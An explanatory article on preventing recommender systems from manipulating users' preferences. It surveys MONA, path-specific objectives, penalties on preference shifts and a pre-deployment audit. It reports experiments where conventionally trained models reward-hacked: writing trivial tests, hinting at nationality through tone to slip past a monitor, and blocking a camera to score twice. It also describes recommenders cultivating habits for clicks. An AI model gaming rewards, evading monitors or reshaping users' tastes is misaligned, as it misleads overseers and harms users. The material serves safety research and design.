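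Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on three tasks, none of which involved a recommender. In each task, they used the same rewards for ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA, and changed only whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

In the first task, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model graded the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but better on a separate set of good tests.

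The second task was to summarize a loan application and then decide on it from the summary alone. The data were rigged so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A right answer earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4. The ordinary model did better, even though a monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. It had learned to signal nationality through tone, describing the same facts more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the stated nationality did not affect its performance.

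The third task is the most relevant to horizons. An agent on a small grid earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a box fall in. The agent can score twice by blocking the camera with one box before pushing both in. With a horizon of one step and good approval, the agent pushed in a single box, as intended. It blocked the camera more often as the horizon grew. When the researchers changed the task so that blocking the camera took two or three boxes, longer horizons remained safe. The break-even formula predicts this pattern, since a longer setup raises *k*.

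The method still worked on the grid when the researchers added noise to the approval. The agent then needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but at some horizons it performed well without using the cheat.

### When the overseer has to learn

The overseer on the grid was artificial, because the researchers computed its approval from a policy that already behaved as intended. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced it with an overseer trained on examples. In the published results for a neural-network agent, the agent cheated in 91.5% of episodes after ordinary training, while with MONA it never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9%. With the best learned overseer, the agent also never cheated, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of episodes.

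That result is weak evidence in either direction. Heath trained the agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most settings only once. An agent that usually fails at the task may also be too weak to cheat. The learned overseer also included a model trained to recognize cheating, but MONA's main attraction is that nobody needs to know what the cheating looks like.

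How the overseer forms its judgement matters more than how noisy it is. In a further loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues calculated approval by having a fixed copy of the model make the decision and scoring the result. The summaries soon conveyed nationality again, even though the learner was still myopic. The same would happen in a recommender if approval came from the user's later clicks. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that if approval exactly matches the future reward available under the best policy, MONA learns that policy. Myopic training therefore need not reduce performance, but in an app that counts clicks over several hundred items, the best policy is the one that creates the quiz habit.

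### Who could oversee a feed

If users provide the approval, the recommender still has an incentive to manipulate them, because according to the MONA paper's analysis, the learner keeps an incentive to influence whatever determines its approval at the current step. If people rate a video after watching it, a video that changes their views can raise its own rating, as when Bob rates conspiracy theories after his conversion. It would be safer to ask people in advance what they want from the feed, though their answers may reflect tastes they acquired from an earlier version of the recommender.

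A company could instead pay editors or trained raters to judge a sample of recommendations without seeing what the user did next, and train a model to imitate their judgments. But they would have to judge what is good for a stranger, and the model would add its own errors.

A language model could make such judgements for every recommendation. *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025) describes using one to ask users clarifying questions, which help separate passing curiosity from lasting interest, and to detect changes in taste by summarizing many sessions. But engineers might then tune the model to predict retention, because retention is easy to measure. A model that predicted retention well would learn that quiz clips lead to more clicks and would approve them. Heath names recommendation as a possible use of MONA and thinks the main difficulty is finding an approval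 signal that captures what users value instead of their engagement.

The size of a step also matters. If the app chose a playlist of 60 items as a single action, the whole quiz plan would fit inside one step. A myopic learner would then choose the quiz plan, because it would earn 20 clicks and the films would earn 18. If the company selected among MONA-trained versions by their engagement in long live tests, this outer loop of selection would also restore the incentive to manipulate users.

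Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for current systems because they think developers can still monitor and correct them. That argument is weaker for recommenders than for coding agents. A coding agent's fake test is easy to spot once someone looks, but a change in a user's tastes may result from manipulation, drift or an ordinary change of mind.

### Leaving changed preferences out of the reward

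Another approach, from a 2022 paper by Farquhar and colleagues, keeps the long horizon but gives the system no credit for reward that comes from changes in users' preferences. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what we want for it and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. Users' preferences are their main example. The training goal is a path-specific objective, which counts all the effects of an action except those that pass through the delicate part.

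For a recommender, the calculation has three steps:

1. Choose a default, such as random recommendations.
2. Estimate how the user's preferences would develop under that default.
3. Score each possible recommendation by the engagement it would bring if preferences developed in that way, whatever the recommendation would really do to them.

If the default leaves the user without a quiz habit, the score uses a 20% click rate for every quiz clip. A plan of 60 quiz clips then scores 12, while 60 films score 18. The quiz plan scores lower at every horizon because *g* is now negative. This objective also removes the incentive to finish a half-formed habit, which a short window leaves in place.

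The system can still respond to changes it didn't plan. In a small example from the paper, an agent's goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. The path-specific agent takes the long way round, but if the person has already fallen in, it uses the short path. Likewise, the app would serve quiz clips to someone who had picked up the habit from a friend.

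A designer can estimate the default development of users' preferences by simulating a trusted policy, specifying a rule for how tastes usually change, or holding preferences at their present value. All three methods need a model of the user. Experiments alone can't identify path-specific effects beyond a single step, because nobody can observe a user who clicks as if their tastes had never changed. A platform would therefore have to rely on assumptions even if it ran thousands of A/B tests.

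### Why preferences still drifted

Farquhar and colleagues tested all three estimates in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation. They kept each recommender's training the same and changed the score that decides which recommenders survive. The new score measured how well a recommender would have done if users' interests had followed the default. They treated interests as delicate, but treated loyalty, meaning how often users return, as something a recommender could legitimately build.

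All three versions slowed the drift in interests by a similar amount, and simulating a random policy worked slightly better than the simpler estimates. Accuracy hardly fell, loyalty changed about as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer.

Users' interests still changed a lot, because accurate recommendations cause drift in this simulation even when the system isn't rewarded for it. The paper describes a harder case, in which the content that best fits a user's current views would also radicalize them. A path-specific system would recommend that content solely because it fits. The method removes the incentive to manipulate, but a designer who wants stable preferences has to specify that goal separately.

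### Penalizing shifts

Carroll and colleagues (2022) list a few "safe shifts", ways for preferences to develop that the designer is willing to trust, rather than defining which changes in taste are bad. The two they use are no change from the user's initial preferences and the natural change that would occur under random recommendations. Training then applies a separate penalty if the items people choose are worth much more to them under their new preferences than under the safe ones.

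With *u*ₜ for the user's present preferences, *u*₀ for the initial ones, *n*ₜ for the natural ones and *x*ₜ for the chosen item, the recommender maximizes the expected sum over time of

uₜ·xₜ + ν₁(u₀·xₜ) + ν₂(nₜ·xₜ).

The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set the strength of the penalty. An item scores well only if the user would also have liked it without the recommender's influence.

The table applies this to the quiz clips, assuming that a user's initial and natural preferences are both those of someone without the habit. It gives the path-specific objective for comparison:

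| Training reward | Loss per item in setup | Gain per item afterwards | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks only | 0.10 | 0.10 | 40 items |
| Penalty with ν₁ + ν₂ = 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 80 items |
| Penalty with ν₁ + ν₂ = 1 | 0.20 | 0 | none |
| Penalty with ν₁ + ν₂ = 2 | 0.30 | −0.10 | none |
| Path-specific objective | 0.10 | −0.10 | none |

If the penalty is weak, manipulation may return when a designer later lengthens the horizon. The strength of the penalty needed also depends on how much the recommender gains from manipulation. If users with the quiz habit clicked on 60% of the clips, the weights would have to add up to 3 to remove the incentive.

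Carroll and colleagues gave all three terms equal weight in the simulation where long-run training had moved users furthest from their natural preferences. Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28. The value of the chosen items rose from about zero to 6.21 when measured by users' initial preferences, and from −1.09 to 4.57 when measured by their natural preferences. The sum of the three scores rose from 6.33 to 16.05.

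The rise in the combined score shows that training worked, since the penalized system was trained to maximize that score. It isn't independent evidence that users were better off. Engagement also dropped sharply, to 5.28, which is below the 5.71 of the myopic system without a penalty. The penalty therefore reduced engagement by more than planning ahead had increased it, so a company would have to value the other two terms for their own sake. Planning did help with those terms, since a myopic system trained on the same penalized reward reached a combined score of only 12.90.

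### Baselines that block welcome change

Measuring influence against users' initial or natural preferences makes any departure from those preferences suspect. Coming to love a podcast that a random feed would never have offered counts as a problem, just as getting hooked on quiz clips does. Carroll and colleagues accept this and describe the approach as deliberately cautious, because any list of safe shifts will be incomplete.

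Carroll and colleagues (2024) take the objection further with the example of Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot trained to satisfy the preferences he had at the start. If he began by endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Using natural preferences avoids some of this problem because they include the changes people would make on their own, but a system tied to them can never help anyone do better than that.

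Optimizing for a user's initial preferences doesn't reliably prevent influence either. A system that serves Derek's initial wish to be a poet turns him into someone who dislikes being one. If the baseline is recorded after Bob's conversion, the system protects his new beliefs.

Carroll and colleagues also consider allowing influence only when every version of the user, before and after the influence, would rate the outcome at least as highly as if the system had done nothing. This rule permits some welcome changes, but it often leaves doing nothing as the only option, as in Bob's case, where his two selves disagree about everything.

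Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, suggest limiting preference change instead of banning it. A system may move a person's expected preferences away from those under a baseline policy, as long as the distance never exceeds a cap and the distances summed over time stay within a budget. The baseline can vary with the setting, so an educational system might be compared with a human tutor. They point out that a baseline of no intervention is wrong when people are already on a harmful course, as in addiction.

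This is more flexible, but a lasting change uses up some of the budget at every step, so a fixed budget eventually rules out any permanent change, including one the user welcomes. Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit speed, but it restricts only how far preferences move and would allow the full distance in one step. A designer could fix both problems by limiting the change between one step and the next. Someone would still have to judge which changes deserve a larger allowance, given the user's interests, and the user is probably the best person to do that.

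### A check before deployment

A designer or outside auditor can test for the incentive without deciding which changes in users are welcome. They can start by listing every time horizon in the system: the discount factor and the time step it applies to, the end of the episode and how training treats it, and the periods covered by the reward labels, the logs, and the tests used to choose between versions.

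Suppose the video app trains with γ = 0.9 per item on 20-item sessions and chooses between versions in two-week tests. The discount factor gives a horizon of about 10 items, the session length gives 20, and the test gives about 700 at 50 items a day. The quiz clips break even at 40 items, so the live test would reward a version that happened to show them, even though training would not. An engineer who looked only at the training code would wrongly conclude that the clips were no concern.

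The next step is to estimate *c*, *g*, *k* and ρ for the shifts that the recommender seems most likely to gain from. Tastes whose holders click more than other users are good candidates, though the difference in clicks may overstate *g*, because some people had the taste before they joined. The randomized three-group experiment described earlier would give better estimates, including of ρ. Estimates of ρ from people who cut down their use would be too low. In the model of *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), a user who gradually leaves the platform drifts back to their original opinion.

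Carroll and colleagues (2022) offer a way to forecast preference shifts from logged data when an experiment would be too slow or risky. They train a network to infer a user's preferences from past feeds and choices, so that the inferred preferences predict the next choice. They then use the network to simulate how the user would respond to a new recommender, one feed at a time. In their tests, it predicted preferences almost as well as a method that was given the true rules for how preferences change. The approach requires logs from varied recommenders and an assumption about how people choose between items.

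The forecasts ranked recommenders more accurately than they scored them. For the long-run system without a penalty, the network predicted that the value of users' choices, measured by their natural preferences, would be 2.05, but the true value was −1.09. A check that passed any system with a positive score would have approved this one. But the network ranked the penalized system above the unpenalized one, so an auditor should compare each candidate with a safer system.

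These estimates give the break-even point, which is best calculated as a range. If the loss on the quiz clips is between 0.08 and 0.12 clicks per item and the gain is between 0.05 and 0.12, the break-even point is between 33 and 68 items. The lower figure is the one to compare with the longest horizon on the list. If the gain fades, the break-even point rises. For example, with the original loss and gain of 0.1, it would go from 40 items to about 50 if 97% of the gain carried over from each item to the next.

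Finally, the auditor trains the recommender in simulation at several discount factors and episode lengths. The formulas predict in advance which settings should lead it to create the quiz habit:

| Episode length | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.97 | γ = 0.98 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 items | no | no | no | no |
| 60 items | no | no | yes | yes |
| 100 items | no | yes | yes | yes |
| No fixed end | no | yes | yes | yes |

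The auditor should do several training runs at each setting, plus a matching set in which users' tastes can't change, to separate manipulation from drift. The auditor should then repeat the runs with daily, weekly and monthly retraining, keeping the log window the same and including the step that selects between versions.

If the habit appears at a setting marked "no", some part of the process probably counts reward further ahead than the list suggests. The most likely places are the value estimate at the end of an episode and the selection step. If the habit doesn't appear at a setting marked "yes", the learner may just have been too weak to find the plan, so the auditor should repeat the check whenever the company deploys a larger model.
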